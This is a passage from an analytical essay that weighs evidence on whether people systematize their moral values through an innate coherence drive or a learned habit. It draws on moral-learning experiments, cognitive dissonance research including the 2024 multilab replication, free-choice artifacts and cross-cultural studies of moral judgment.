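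Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, studied what happens when following a learned moral rule comes to have drawbacks. They asked 130 people to imagine that kidnappers were holding two groups hostage and would release whichever group the participant chose. A pictured die represented each group, with small human figures inside its spots. Both dice always showed the same number of people, but one had fewer spots, with more people in each. Some participants saw the word "correct" whenever they saved the group with fewer spots, and others whenever they saved the group with more. After 30 rounds with this feedback, participants completed 20 rounds without it and kept following the rule they had learned, though it had no moral content.

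In a second experiment, Kusev and colleagues sometimes made the rule conflict with saving more people, and participants then preferred to save more people. So a moral habit can persist after the feedback that created it stops, and people may still abandon it when following it would lead to a worse result. This matches the prediction in the table for a learned heuristic. But the participants had learned to pick out dice, which is very different from systematizing their values, and the rounds without feedback came immediately after the training. A habit built up over years of schooling might be much harder to override.

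### A small model of learning

Suppose w(d) is the strength of a person's pull toward resolving a conflict of values in domain d, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the strongest possible). A drive makes w the same in every domain, say 0.85. A learned heuristic starts at 0 and changes with experience. When the person systematizes in domain d and receives a reward r, the new value of w(d) is

w(d) + a(r − w(d)),

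where a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The pull rises if the reward exceeds the current w and falls if it is smaller. A fraction s of the change also passes to each related domain, with a larger s for more similar domains.

Suppose a teacher sets the woman a series of ethics essays and praises her whenever she brings many cases under one rule. Let praise count as r = 1, and let a = 0.2. After the first essay, her pull in ethics, w, is 0 + 0.2(1 − 0) = 0.20. After the second, it is 0.20 + 0.2(1 − 0.20) = 0.36, and after the tenth it is 0.89. Because w starts at 0, she would never have begun by herself, so the teacher had to prompt her first attempts.

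How far the habit spreads depends on s, the share of each change that carries over to another topic. Suppose s is 0.3 for politics and 0.05 for food if transfer is narrow, and 0.95 and 0.9 if it is wide. Then suppose she writes ten more essays and nobody praises them, so r = 0. Each essay removes 20% of the remaining pull if the habit fades as fast as it grew, or perhaps 0.5% if extinction is slow.

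| | Ethics | Politics | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence drive, at any time | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Narrow habit after ten praised essays | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Narrow habit after ten more without praise, fast extinction | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Wide habit after ten praised essays | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Wide habit after ten more without praise, slow extinction | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The narrow habit with fast extinction is easy to distinguish from a drive. The wide habit with slow extinction is harder to distinguish because it is nearly as strong for food as for ethics and would lose half its strength only after about 138 unpraised essays, compared with a little over three at the faster rate. A psychologist who met the woman as an adult and saw only her behavior would probably conclude that she had a drive. Meeting her before her first essay would have given the psychologist a much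 better chance of telling the difference, because a drive would already have given her a pull of 0.85 in every domain, and the habit none.

Extinction might be slow because the rewards were irregular. In animals and people, habits often last longer after irregular rewards, because a missed reward is nothing new. The formula doesn't capture this, so I have assumed a lower rate. Extinction might also be slow because the rewards never really stop. Pope pointed out that if a trainer makes a sound before giving a dog its treats, the sound eventually becomes rewarding too. If the woman has come to enjoy tidying up an argument, and the enjoyment counts as r = 0.85, her pull will settle at 0.85 even if nobody praises her again.

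Researchers have applied similar formulas to moral learning. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* describes simulated agents that give more weight to someone's welfare when considering it leads to better results than they expected. It compares agents in markets, which reward cooperation with strangers, with agents in non-market settings. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave human participants 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to quit a job in a laboratory that tests on animals. Participants chose whether to follow a moral rule or do what seemed to have the best consequences, then read what happened. Weighing costs and benefits always turned out well for some participants, while following the rule always turned out well for the others.

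Both groups adapted. In the first experiment, the share choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52% to 68% in the group where it succeeded and fell from 56% to 44% in the other. One of the models Maier and colleagues fitted to people's choices updates the value of each strategy much as the formula above updates w. A model in which people estimate each strategy's chance of a good outcome fitted better, so the formula at best roughly approximates what people do.

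The habit also spread, but only in some people. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine research and a charity for conventional medical research. Those who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity £98 on average, and the others gave it £87. When Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people and more charities, they couldn't detect an effect on donations across the whole sample, but they did find one among people whose earlier choices suggested that they had learned about the two strategies, not just whether it was better to act or hold back. How far the habit spreads therefore depends partly on what a person thinks earned the reward. The woman may look for principles elsewhere if she thinks her teacher liked her general principles, but she may learn only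 something about lying if she thinks the teacher liked her conclusion about it.

These experiments show that people can learn a way of making moral decisions and carry it into new situations. They don't show that people learn to systematize, because the rewards were good outcomes and didn't depend on consistency, and one group learned to rely more on rules. In the second experiment, learning about strategies was the best fit for the choices of 89% of participants in the cost–benefit group, compared with 28% in the rule group. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because cost–benefit reasoning is a single strategy that applied to all 13 dilemmas, while the relevant moral rule kept changing. If they are right, a broad principle has an advantage in learning because every case it covers can reinforce it, and people could come to favor broad principles without caring about simplicity.

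How people store what they learn may also affect how quickly it fades. Someone who has attached value directly to a strategy may keep using it after it stops working, while someone who uses it because she expects certain results can drop it once she hears that the results have changed. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* describes a 125-round task designed to separate these two kinds of learning. Each choice usually leads to one situation and occasionally to another, and the situations differ in how likely they are to end well. If a choice leads to its less common situation and things turn out well, a person who attaches value directly to the choice will tend to repeat it, but a person who keeps track of the situations will tend to switch, because the other choice leads to that situation more often.

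### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation supports one account over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose we start by thinking a coherence drive and a narrow learned habit are equally likely explanations of the woman's behavior. The probabilities that follow are invented.

We first observe that she looks for a general principle whenever two of her moral values clash. Suppose that, given what we know about her ethics essays, this had an 80% chance of happening if she has a drive and also an 80% chance if she has a habit. The probability of a drive is then (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8), which is still 50%. The observation doesn't help us choose between the accounts because it fits both equally well.

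Then we learn that she also looks for a principle when her tastes in food clash, although nobody ever rewarded her for this. Say the chance of this is 60% with a drive but only 10% with a narrow habit. The probability of a drive becomes (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 86%. If she had not looked for a principle, which has a 40% chance with a drive and a 90% chance with a narrow habit, the probability of a drive would have fallen to about 31%.

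A defender of the habit account could object that the learned habit might be wide. Suppose a wide habit would give her a 50% chance of looking for a principle about food, and that wide and narrow habits are equally likely. The habit account then gives the observation a 30% chance, the average of 50% and 10%, and the probability of a drive rises only to 67%. Allowing for a wide habit makes this observation weaker evidence against the habit account, but it also makes the opposite observation weaker evidence for it. If she had ignored the clash over food, the probability of a drive would have fallen to 36%, not 31%. Shard theorists face the same trade-off when they say that suitable histories could produce almost any set of values.

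### Confounds

A result that seems to favor one account may have another cause, because people can fail to systematize from a lack of motivation or a lack of skill. Suppose the chance that someone finds a principle is her motivation multiplied by her skill. A person with a motivation of 0.8 and a skill of 0.3 would succeed 24% of the time, and so would a person with a motivation of 0.3 and a skill of 0.8. Education could raise either number, and cognitive load could lower either. To measure motivation more directly, a researcher could point out a clash between someone's values, offer a ready-made principle that resolves it, and see whether the person wants it.

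Social pressure can look like an inner motive, because participants may try to seem consistent when they think the experimenter expects it. In their fourth experiment, Maier and colleagues tested for this by measuring transfer in what appeared to be an unrelated study by different researchers, about two hours later on average. People who had learned about strategies still showed the effect, so a wish to please the first experimenters can't explain it. Social pressure from earlier in life is harder to exclude. Pope thinks people's feedback on one another's preferences shapes which parts of their own thinking they endorse, so someone whose parents praised her for being principled may remain principled when she is alone.

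Her feelings might help show whether her values have changed at all. In *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, a discussion of Ngo's post, one contributor argued that people who follow a simplified set of values that conflicts with their real ones will probably feel bad. If the woman follows her principle and tells her friend a kind lie, then feels guilty for days, she may still value honesty for its own sake.

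The hardest possibility to exclude is an inborn drive that people learn how to satisfy. Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected them with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although its water had always been unpleasant. Their appetite for salt was inborn, and experience had only taught them where to find it. People might similarly be born with a wish for coherence and learn at school how to satisfy it. Educated people would then systematize more than others, as the learned-heuristic account also predicts.

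In the model, a drive of this kind might start at 0.4 in every domain and grow with reward. After ten praised essays, it would reach 0.94 in ethics, compared with 0.89 for a habit that started at 0. No realistic measurement of people's values could detect that difference. If the praise stopped for long enough, the drive would sink back toward 0.4 and the habit toward 0, but with slow extinction that could take hundreds of essays. In the rat experiment, researchers avoided this problem by creating a need and then looking for behavior that no reward had taught. A comparable test of values would need people with little training in systematizing, and a kind of clash they had never met.

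Genetic evidence wouldn't distinguish the two accounts either. A critic of shard theory argued that it treats people too much as blank slates, since twin studies and similar research suggest that many values are partly heritable. Pope replied to this kind of objection that he expects genes and environment to matter about equally for most traits. He thinks genes work mainly by setting what a person finds rewarding. Someone who finds sugar unusually rewarding is more likely to develop a taste for sweets, and someone who finds tidy arguments unusually rewarding could likewise acquire the systematizing habit faster than her classmates. So if identical twins systematize to a similar degree, they may have inherited a drive for coherence, or they may have learned the habit because they both found the same lessons rewarding.

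## Is there an inner discomfort that pushes people toward consistency?

Psychologists have argued about a drive for consistency since 1957, when Leon Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance. Dissonance, in his view, is the discomfort people feel when they hold conflicting attitudes or act against their attitudes. He compared it to hunger because it is unpleasant and pushes people to do something that relieves it. Suppose the woman with the novelist friend tells him that his bad novel is wonderful. She doesn't believe what she said, so she should feel uneasy, and she can relieve that unease by deciding that the novel isn't so bad.

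Changing one's mind about a novel is a much smaller step than reorganizing one's values. But cognitive dissonance is the nearest thing to a coherence drive that psychologists have tested at length. Festinger thought that almost any two related thoughts could clash, whatever their subject, and that people would want to remove the clash even without a reward.

He also thought that dissonance came in degrees. Roughly, it depends on the share of a person's relevant thoughts that conflict with what they did, with important thoughts counting for more. For example, a student finds a task boring, a thought with a weight of 4, and then tells someone it was fun. If the student was paid $1 to say so, that poor excuse has a weight of 1, and the conflicting share is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. If he was paid $20, the excuse might have a weight of 12, and the share falls to 4 / (4 + 12), or 25%. The smaller payment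 should leave him more uncomfortable, and so more likely to decide that he enjoyed the task.

Festinger and James Carlsmith reported this pattern in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Students who got $1 for telling the next participant that a dull task was interesting later gave it an average rating of 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, while those who got $20 rated it −0.05. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues explain in the textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance* that the result challenged the prevailing reinforcement theory, which implied that larger rewards would produce larger changes. Shard theory could still explain the result, because the learned-heuristic account is about habits that people bring to the laboratory. A student who has often had to explain himself may look for a way to justify a lie he told for $1, whereas $20 would already be a justification.

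Later researchers mostly varied freedom instead of money. In the usual experiment, students write an essay in favor of a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and simply tells the others to begin. Students in the second group can blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel less dissonance and change their attitudes less.

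In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem offered an explanation that needed no drive. His self-perception theory holds that people often work out their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they have done. An observer who sees a student praise a task for $1 will guess that he liked it, but will learn little from seeing him praise it for $20. When Bem described Festinger's experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess the students' attitudes, their guesses followed the same pattern as the students' own ratings. The theory also explains why freedom of choice matters, since an essay reveals more about its writer if she could have refused to write it. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald later argued that tests meant to decide between the two theories were inconclusive, but only Festinger's theory required a feeling of discomfort, which researchers could look for.

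### The pill and the polygraph

Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the pill*, gave 77 male first-year students a placebo, supposedly for a separate experiment. They told one group that the pill would make them tense, another that it would relax them, and a third that it had no side effects. The students then all wrote essays against their own views, but only some were given a free choice about whether to do so.

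Among students who expected no side effects, those with a free choice moved further toward the position in their essay than those without one. This difference almost vanished when students expected the pill to make them tense, and grew when they expected it to relax them. A student who felt tense after writing the essay could blame the pill if he expected it to make him tense, and leave his attitude unchanged. If he expected the pill to relax him but felt tense anyway, he had reason to think that something was bothering him a great deal. Bem's theory has trouble explaining this result, because if students simply inferred their attitudes from their behavior, their beliefs about the pill shouldn't matter.

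The experiment had only about 13 students in each of its six groups, and Zanna and Cooper inferred the tension without measuring it. In 1978 they and Peter Taves used real drugs but told everyone that the pill was a placebo. Among students who freely chose to write the essay, a sedative reduced attitude change to about the level of students who had no choice, and an amphetamine increased it. The amphetamine also changed the attitudes of students who had no choice. This suggests that a person may change an attitude to explain agitation that has another cause. Such a process would respond to discomfort in general, and inconsistency would be only one of its triggers.

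Croyle and Cooper (1983), in *Dissonance Arousal*, looked for physical signs of this tension. In their first experiment, 30 male students at Princeton who opposed a campus ban on alcohol listed arguments for or against the ban. Students who freely argued for the ban moved 7.2 points toward it on a 31-point scale. Those who had to argue for it moved 2.5 points toward it, and those who freely argued against it moved 2.4 points away from it. In the second experiment, another 30 students did the same while electrodes recorded their heart rate and the small jumps in skin conductance that accompany emotional stress. Students who had freely argued for the ban averaged 8.1 jumps in the three minutes after writing, compared with 5.5 for those without a choice and 4.6 for those who had written what they believed. Heart rates hardly differed between the groups.

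But attitudes in the second experiment shifted by only 0.2 points on average. Croyle and Cooper think the students blamed the recording equipment for their tension, since the experimenter had mentioned that most people felt uneasy about it at first. That explanation fits the pill experiment, but Croyle and Cooper still found arousal in one set of students and attitude change in another. They had to rely on the earlier drug experiment to show that the arousal caused the change.

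### The 2024 replication

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the first Princeton experiment on a much larger scale. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and analyzed the attitudes of 3,822 of them. Nearly all the laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the topic, but one in Norway used harder exams and one in Iran used classes at 6 a.m. The researchers added a third group, whose members freely wrote about other policies the university might examine, so they had a choice but no conflict with their own views.

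| Group average | Freely wrote for the policy | Had to write for the policy | Freely wrote about other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterward (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Rise in support since an earlier survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

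Students with a free choice did feel freer, but they ended up no more favorable to the policy. The effect size, d, is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. For free choice, d was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), compared with 2.40 in the Princeton experiment. Writing for the policy, rather than about something else, had an effect of 0.26. The results did not differ significantly between laboratories, and they barely changed when Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who hadn't followed the instructions.

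This evidence counts less against Festinger's original theory than against the later versions that made choice essential. Students who wrote against their views felt worse than the others and moved toward what they had written. But the discomfort may not have caused the change in attitude. Among students who freely wrote in favor of higher fees, each extra point of discomfort went with 0.28 points less support for them, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort or conflict explained the effect of the essay. They asked about these feelings only after the attitude question, so students who had already changed their minds may have remembered the writing as less unpleasant. Strong opponents of higher fees may also have hated writing the essay and kept their original views.

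The students may simply have persuaded themselves, since those who wrote for the policy spent several minutes thinking of reasons for it and the comparison group didn't. A better comparison group would be students who had no opinion on fees. If writing the same arguments changed their views just as much, a drive for consistency wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

The replication doesn't much support Bem's theory either. His theory also predicts that choice should matter, because people should learn more about their own views from an essay they freely chose to write. The result also casts doubt on the pill experiment, in which Zanna and Cooper measured how a story about a pill altered the effect of free choice. If free choice has close to no effect, it is hard to see what the story could have removed.

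### The critics and the reply

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, longtime dissonance researchers, objected that the students without a choice had felt too free. These students rated their freedom at 4.44 on average, close to the middle of the scale, so they may have felt dissonance too. The two researchers also suspected that students had blamed their tension on the COVID-19 pandemic, that the essays were too long, and that a short unrelated task at the start had made the essay seem less important. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalyzed the data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of group. Students who wrote for the policy moved toward it only if they reported feeling free.

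In their reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) compared the replication with 61 other studies that had measured perceived choice. People in the replication's no-choice group did feel freer than usual. But in nine of the other studies that group felt even freer, and the researchers who ran them had interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory. Sleegers and colleagues also pointed out that if participants had blamed the pandemic for their discomfort, the effect of writing the essay should have disappeared, and it didn't. And if a short task beforehand is enough to prevent dissonance, people should rarely feel any in daily life, because they are nearly always doing something.

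They were cautious about the reanalysis because nobody had randomly assigned students to feel free. Someone who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free when writing in favor of them and may also be harder to persuade, even without dissonance. Among students who wrote about other policies, those who felt freer changed their attitudes in the opposite direction, and dissonance theory doesn't explain why.

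Another critic, in *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?*, complained that the replication mentioned no pilot test. Vaidis and colleagues had tested 15 possible essay topics in advance, but that is different from a trial run of the whole procedure. Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann (2024) were less sympathetic to such objections in general, noting that when a finding fails to replicate, the results usually vary little between laboratories, and that the researchers' eminence doesn't predict whether a replication succeeds.

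The older experiments give little reason to distrust the new one. Sleegers and colleagues examined 104 studies that used the essay method and found an average of about 17 people per condition. None of the earlier researchers had registered their plans in advance. A researcher needs 86 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.43, which is typical in social psychology. With 17, the chance is about one in four, so if the effect were that size, roughly three quarters of such experiments should have missed it. Sleegers and colleagues suspect that many did and went unpublished.

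Evidence from outside the laboratory is also unfavorable. According to *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, conscripts don't come to justify military service as the theory predicts, students in fraternities with harsh initiations don't feel more solidarity, and cults usually don't survive a failed prophecy. The conscripts are the weakest case, because they had no choice, and many dissonance theorists would expect them to feel little need to justify their service. Cult members who gave up their homes for a prophecy are closer to what Festinger had in mind, since he helped make such a group famous in *When Prophecy Fails*.

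Buttlar and colleagues, including Vaidis, conclude that the theory may be sound even if its most popular experiment isn't. They recommend measuring discomfort directly and using other methods, such as reminding people of times when they didn't follow the advice they give others.

### Monkeys, preschoolers and people with amnesia

Even if the discomfort is real, people may have learned to feel it. Joel Cooper, who worked on both the pill and the skin-conductance experiments, has proposed this. Parents scold children for spilling milk, hitting a brother or telling a lie, and Cooper thinks children generalize from this and come to feel bad whenever they are responsible for a bad result. He thinks this learned feeling is what psychologists call dissonance. On this view, a person who acts inconsistently is bothered by what her action may bring about, such as higher fees, and not by the inconsistency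 itself.

A motive of that kind would be both general and learned, but it wouldn't be a drive for coherence. In 1989 Steven Scher and Cooper reported that people changed their attitudes after causing unwanted results, whether or not they had acted against their views. In 1996, however, Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues reported attitude change without any bad result. By Sleegers and colleagues' count, the 1989 experiment had 80 participants and two of the 1996 experiments had 20 and 22, so neither side has much evidence. Harmon-Jones has also suggested that people might have an inborn dislike of inconsistency because conflicting thoughts get in the way of acting, and an animal that can't decide what to do may miss a meal or be eaten.

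One way to test whether the motive is learned is to study subjects who were never taught to justify themselves. Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007), in *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, gave capuchin monkeys a choice between two colors of candy they had seemed to like equally, then offered the rejected color alongside a third they had seemed to like just as much. The monkeys took the third color about 60% of the time, as though rejecting a candy had made them like it less. They showed no such aversion when the experimenter had made the first choice for them. Four-year-old children behaved similarly with stickers.

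Researchers disagree about whether animals reduce dissonance. The psychologist Thomas Zentall has proposed that a simpler process of contrast explains some of their behavior, since food may seem better after hard work. Responding to Zentall in *Clarifying concepts in cognitive dissonance theory*, Harmon-Jones (2017) argued that dissonance reduction in animals, if it occurs, would favor Festinger's original theory over revisions in which the conflict has to involve a person's idea of herself.

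In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (2001), Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues studied patients who could not form lasting new memories. The patients ranked a set of art prints, chose between pairs of them, and ranked the set again. The second time, they ranked the prints they had chosen higher and the ones they had rejected lower. Their rankings shifted about as much as those of healthy people, although they couldn't remember which prints they had chosen. This suggests that people's preferences can shift to match a choice without their recalling it. The result is weaker evidence on whether the process is inborn, because the patients had spent years learning before they lost their memory, and old habits often survive that kind of damage.

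### How stable tastes can look like changing ones

All of these studies used versions of the free-choice method, in which people or animals show how much they like several things, choose between two that they like about equally, and then show their liking again. The economist Keith Chen noticed that the monkeys' behavior was close to what he would expect if their tastes had never changed. Suppose a monkey likes red, blue and green candy almost equally, but with slight preferences too small for the experimenter to notice. There are six possible orders. If the monkey takes red over blue, only three remain:

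- red, blue, green
- red, green, blue
- green, red, blue

Green ranks above blue in two of the three rankings. A monkey with fixed tastes should therefore choose green over blue about 67% of the time, slightly more often than the real monkeys did. Letting the experimenter make the first choice doesn't remove the problem, because that choice gives no information about the monkey's tastes.

Chen and Jane Risen extended the argument to human ratings in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). Suppose a man rates two posters 5 out of 10, but his ratings are imprecise, and his real liking for each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. When he chooses one, half the time he likes them equally and picks at random. The other half, he likes one at 6 and the other at 4, and he picks the 6. If he then rates them again accurately, the chosen poster will be 2 points ahead in half the cases and tied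 in the other half. Its average lead will have risen from zero to 1 point, although his liking for the posters never changed.

Chen and Risen checked this by having some people rate everything twice before choosing. The items these people later chose rose between the two ratings, and the items they later rejected fell. Choosing couldn't have caused a shift that came before it. To show a real effect of choice, a study would have to find a larger shift than the one in this group.

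Researchers who made the correction still found an effect. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, combined 43 studies designed to avoid the artifact and estimated an effect size of 0.40. Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) had monkeys and children choose between items they couldn't see, so their choices couldn't reflect existing tastes, and both tended to avoid what they had passed up. Silver, Stahl and colleagues (2020), in *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*, found a similar pattern in 189 infants, who were too young to have learned much about defending their decisions.

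The evidence for choice changing liking is therefore better than the evidence for free choice changing attitudes after an essay, and the effect doesn't seem to require schooling or argument. This supports the idea that something inborn is involved, but it may not be a drive. None of these experiments shows that a monkey feels bad about the blue candy. Its brain might simply mark whatever it passes up as less worth having, which would save it from reconsidering every decision. That would bring its liking into line with its past choices even if the monkey didn't care whether its preferences fit together.

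### People who don't mind being inconsistent

If everyone had a strong drive for consistency, we would expect few people to say they don't care about it. *Preference for Consistency* (Cialdini, Trost and Newsom, 1995) introduced an 18-item questionnaire on which people rate how much they want to act in line with their beliefs, seem predictable to others, and have predictable friends. The researchers found that several well-known consistency effects, including the effect of free choice in essay writing, appeared among people with high scores but not among those with low scores.

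This could explain why some experiments succeed and others fail, but the replication still gives little support for an effect of free choice. If half the students had high scores and the other half didn't respond to choice, the average effect would be half the effect among high scorers. Since the upper limit of the confidence interval for the average was 0.04, the effect among high scorers would probably be no larger than about 0.08. It could be larger only if low scorers responded in the opposite direction. Bator and Cialdini (2006) raised the possibility of such "anticonsistency" in some people, but their two experiments averaged only 31 and 11 people per condition.

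Low scores are compatible with an inborn drive, since a drive can be weak in some people, and people may be poor judges of their own motives. But the scores fit a learned habit equally well, and researchers have found that people in different cultures feel the need to justify different choices. The questionnaire also mixes private and public motives. A man who wants his colleagues to find him predictable may be protecting his reputation, and might not mind a contradiction that only he could see.

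### From discomfort to principles

Suppose that Festinger was right and the woman feels a pang after praising her friend's novel. She can ease it by deciding that the novel has its merits, that one compliment hardly matters, or that her friend left her no choice by asking in front of his mother. Psychologists have reported all three responses in the laboratory, where people change an attitude, play down its importance or deny responsibility. In experiments by Gosling, Denizeau and Oberlé (2006), students who had a chance to deny responsibility for their essays no longer changed their attitudes, apparently because the denial had already eased their discomfort.

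People can relieve the discomfort of inconsistency without making their values any simpler. Buttlar and colleagues describe a man, Paul, who speaks passionately against cruelty to animals while eating a steak. He can feel better by deciding that animals on ethical farms don't suffer. If he were systematizing, he would ask what makes suffering matter and whether his answer applies to cattle, and he might arrive at a principle that required him to give up the steak. Someone who only wanted to stop feeling uncomfortable would have little reason to pursue those questions.

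Discomfort could still prompt people to systematize their values. Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2018), in *Dissonance and Abstraction*, reported that inner conflict led people to think more abstractly, which could help them see two rules as cases of one principle. But the study had only about 21 people per condition, and thinking abstractly for a few minutes is very different from adopting a new value. The woman would also need a reason to prefer a principle to the easier remedies, and dissonance theory doesn't supply one. She might have one if she likes simplicity, or if a teacher once praised her for finding general rules. Otherwise, she can relieve the discomfort by persuading herself that the novel is quite good. She would then keep both of her old rules, and the conflict could return when he shows her the sequel.

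## Do schooling and culture decide who systematizes?

If people learn to systematize their values, the habit should be common among those whose parents, teachers or employers rewarded it and rare among those who were never rewarded for it. A general drive for coherence should appear in both groups. Nobody has a record of all the rewards a person has received, so researchers compare people whose histories probably differ because of their class, country, schooling or profession.

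### Harmless offenses in Brazil and the United States

Sotala suggested that people took the habit of systematizing from science, and relied partly on Haidt's interviews with students and working-class adults. Those interviews were part of a larger study, reported in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993). The researchers read short stories to 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor northeast and Porto Alegre in the wealthier south. In each city they interviewed 30 university students, 30 poorer adults of about the same age, and 30 children aged 10 to 12 from each social class.

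They wrote the stories to offend people without describing any harm. A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. In a story told only to adults, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Interviewers asked whether each act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, and whether seeing it would bother the participant. They also asked whether someone should stop or punish the act, and whether it would be a bad custom in a country where people often did it. The table gives the average share of these stories that participants in each group condemned even as a foreign custom.

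| | Recife | Porto Alegre | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 26% | 29% | 14% |
| Poorer adults | 70% | 64% | 63% |
| Richer children | 82% | 58% | 25% |
| Poorer children | 93% | 86% | 72% |

Among adults, the classes differed by 35 to 49 percentage points within each city, while the averages for the three cities were less than 10 points apart. Philadelphia's students had more in common with Brazilian students than with the poorer adults who lived near their campus. Haidt has since described the study as showing much more variation within nations than between them, which is true of the adults but not of the children. The share of stories that children condemned was 39 points higher in Recife than in Philadelphia, but differed by only 11 points between the two classes in Recife.

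The classes didn't differ significantly in how often they saw harm, and the gap between the poorer adults and the students remained when Haidt and colleagues kept only the answers in which someone called an act harmless but said it would bother them. Perceived harm therefore doesn't fully explain the gap. In Philadelphia, all the students were white and all the poorer adults were Black, but race can't fully explain the gap either, because the class difference was still 35 points in Porto Alegre, where everyone interviewed was white.

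The two classes also gave different reasons. In Philadelphia, 59% of the students' reasons referred to harm, rights or freedom, compared with 16% of the poorer adults'. The poorer adults more often mentioned duty or respect, or just restated the rule, for example by saying that it's wrong to eat your dog. In his later book *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt recalls interviewing them outside a McDonald's. When he asked why an act was wrong, many paused for a long time or stared at him in disbelief that he needed to ask, whereas the students had answered easily.

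This is roughly what the learned-heuristic account predicts, since universities reward people for giving general reasons. But the students may only have had more practice at justifying themselves. The children's answers suggest that more than practice is involved. Philadelphia's richer children condemned far fewer stories than the poorer ones, but both groups referred to harm, rights or freedom about equally often (27% and 26% of their reasons). The richer children were therefore already judging the stories much as the students did, though they didn't give the same reasons.

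It is less clear that the students were applying a principle. Someone who followed the rule that only harmful acts are wrong would condemn every act she thought harmful and no others. In the four most permissive groups (the students in all three cities and Philadelphia's richer children), people's answers about harm matched their condemnation of foreign customs only 66% of the time. In the groups that condemned most of the stories, people's answers about whether an act bothered them matched their condemnation 70% of the time. The comparison is rough because these figures depend partly on how often each group gave each answer. Still, the students don't seem to have followed a principle any more closely than the others followed their feelings. Haidt and colleagues couldn't tell whether the students' beliefs about harm caused their judgments or justified them afterward. One child who condemned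 the woman with the flag hesitantly suggested that the flag might clog the drain.

Even a person who applies a single principle may never have systematized anything. If a student's parents taught her only that hurting people is wrong, her values were simple from the start. To see systematizing, researchers would have to follow people as their values changed. The study offers only a hint of such change. In Recife, the share of stories the students condemned was 56 points lower than the share the richer children condemned, while the gap between poorer adults and poorer children was 23 points. University may have changed the students' values, but the study compared different people, and those who reach university may have been unusual as children. Haidt and colleagues also mention some evidence that students' morality broadens again after they leave. A habit of systematizing that depended on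 approval in seminars would fade like this, but so would opinions picked up from friends.

### Dissonance across cultures

Culture may also affect which inconsistencies bother people. In 1997 Steven Heine and Darrin Lehman asked Canadian and Japanese participants to choose between two music CDs that they liked about equally. Afterward, the Canadians rated the chosen CD higher and the rejected one lower, but the Japanese participants didn't. In 2005 Etsuko Hoshino-Browne and colleagues reported that European Canadians justified choices they made for themselves, while Asian Canadians who identified strongly with their Asian heritage justified choices they made for a friend.

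One interpretation is that everyone dislikes some kinds of inconsistency and culture determines which ones. This could fit either an inborn drive, if people learn what counts as a conflict, or a habit learned separately in each culture. But these experiments used the free-choice method, in which stable tastes can appear to change. The size of the apparent change depends on how imprecise people's first ratings are and how closely their choices follow their tastes. If either differs between cultures, the results could differ even if nobody's tastes changed.

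*Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* is a plan to avoid this problem by reanalyzing data from 18 countries in Vaidis and colleagues' essay experiment. It predicts that writing an essay will change attitudes more among people who think of themselves as independent individuals, and more in individualistic countries. The plan contains no results. There may be little for culture to explain, because free choice had almost no effect in the original analysis and the results didn't differ significantly between laboratories. Culture could still matter if free choice had opposite effects on different people that canceled out.

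### Children and extra schooling

Economists have measured how the consistency of people's choices changes with age and education. Consistency measures systematizing only indirectly, but if schooling creates a general habit of removing conflict, it should probably also make choices more consistent.

In *GARP for Kids* (2001), William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry had children and undergraduates choose between combinations of juice boxes and bags of chips. They checked whether the choices passed GARP, an economists' test of consistency. About a quarter of the seven-year-olds passed, compared with just over 60% of the eleven-year-olds and about 65% of the undergraduates. Even the seven-year-olds did better than they would have by choosing at random.

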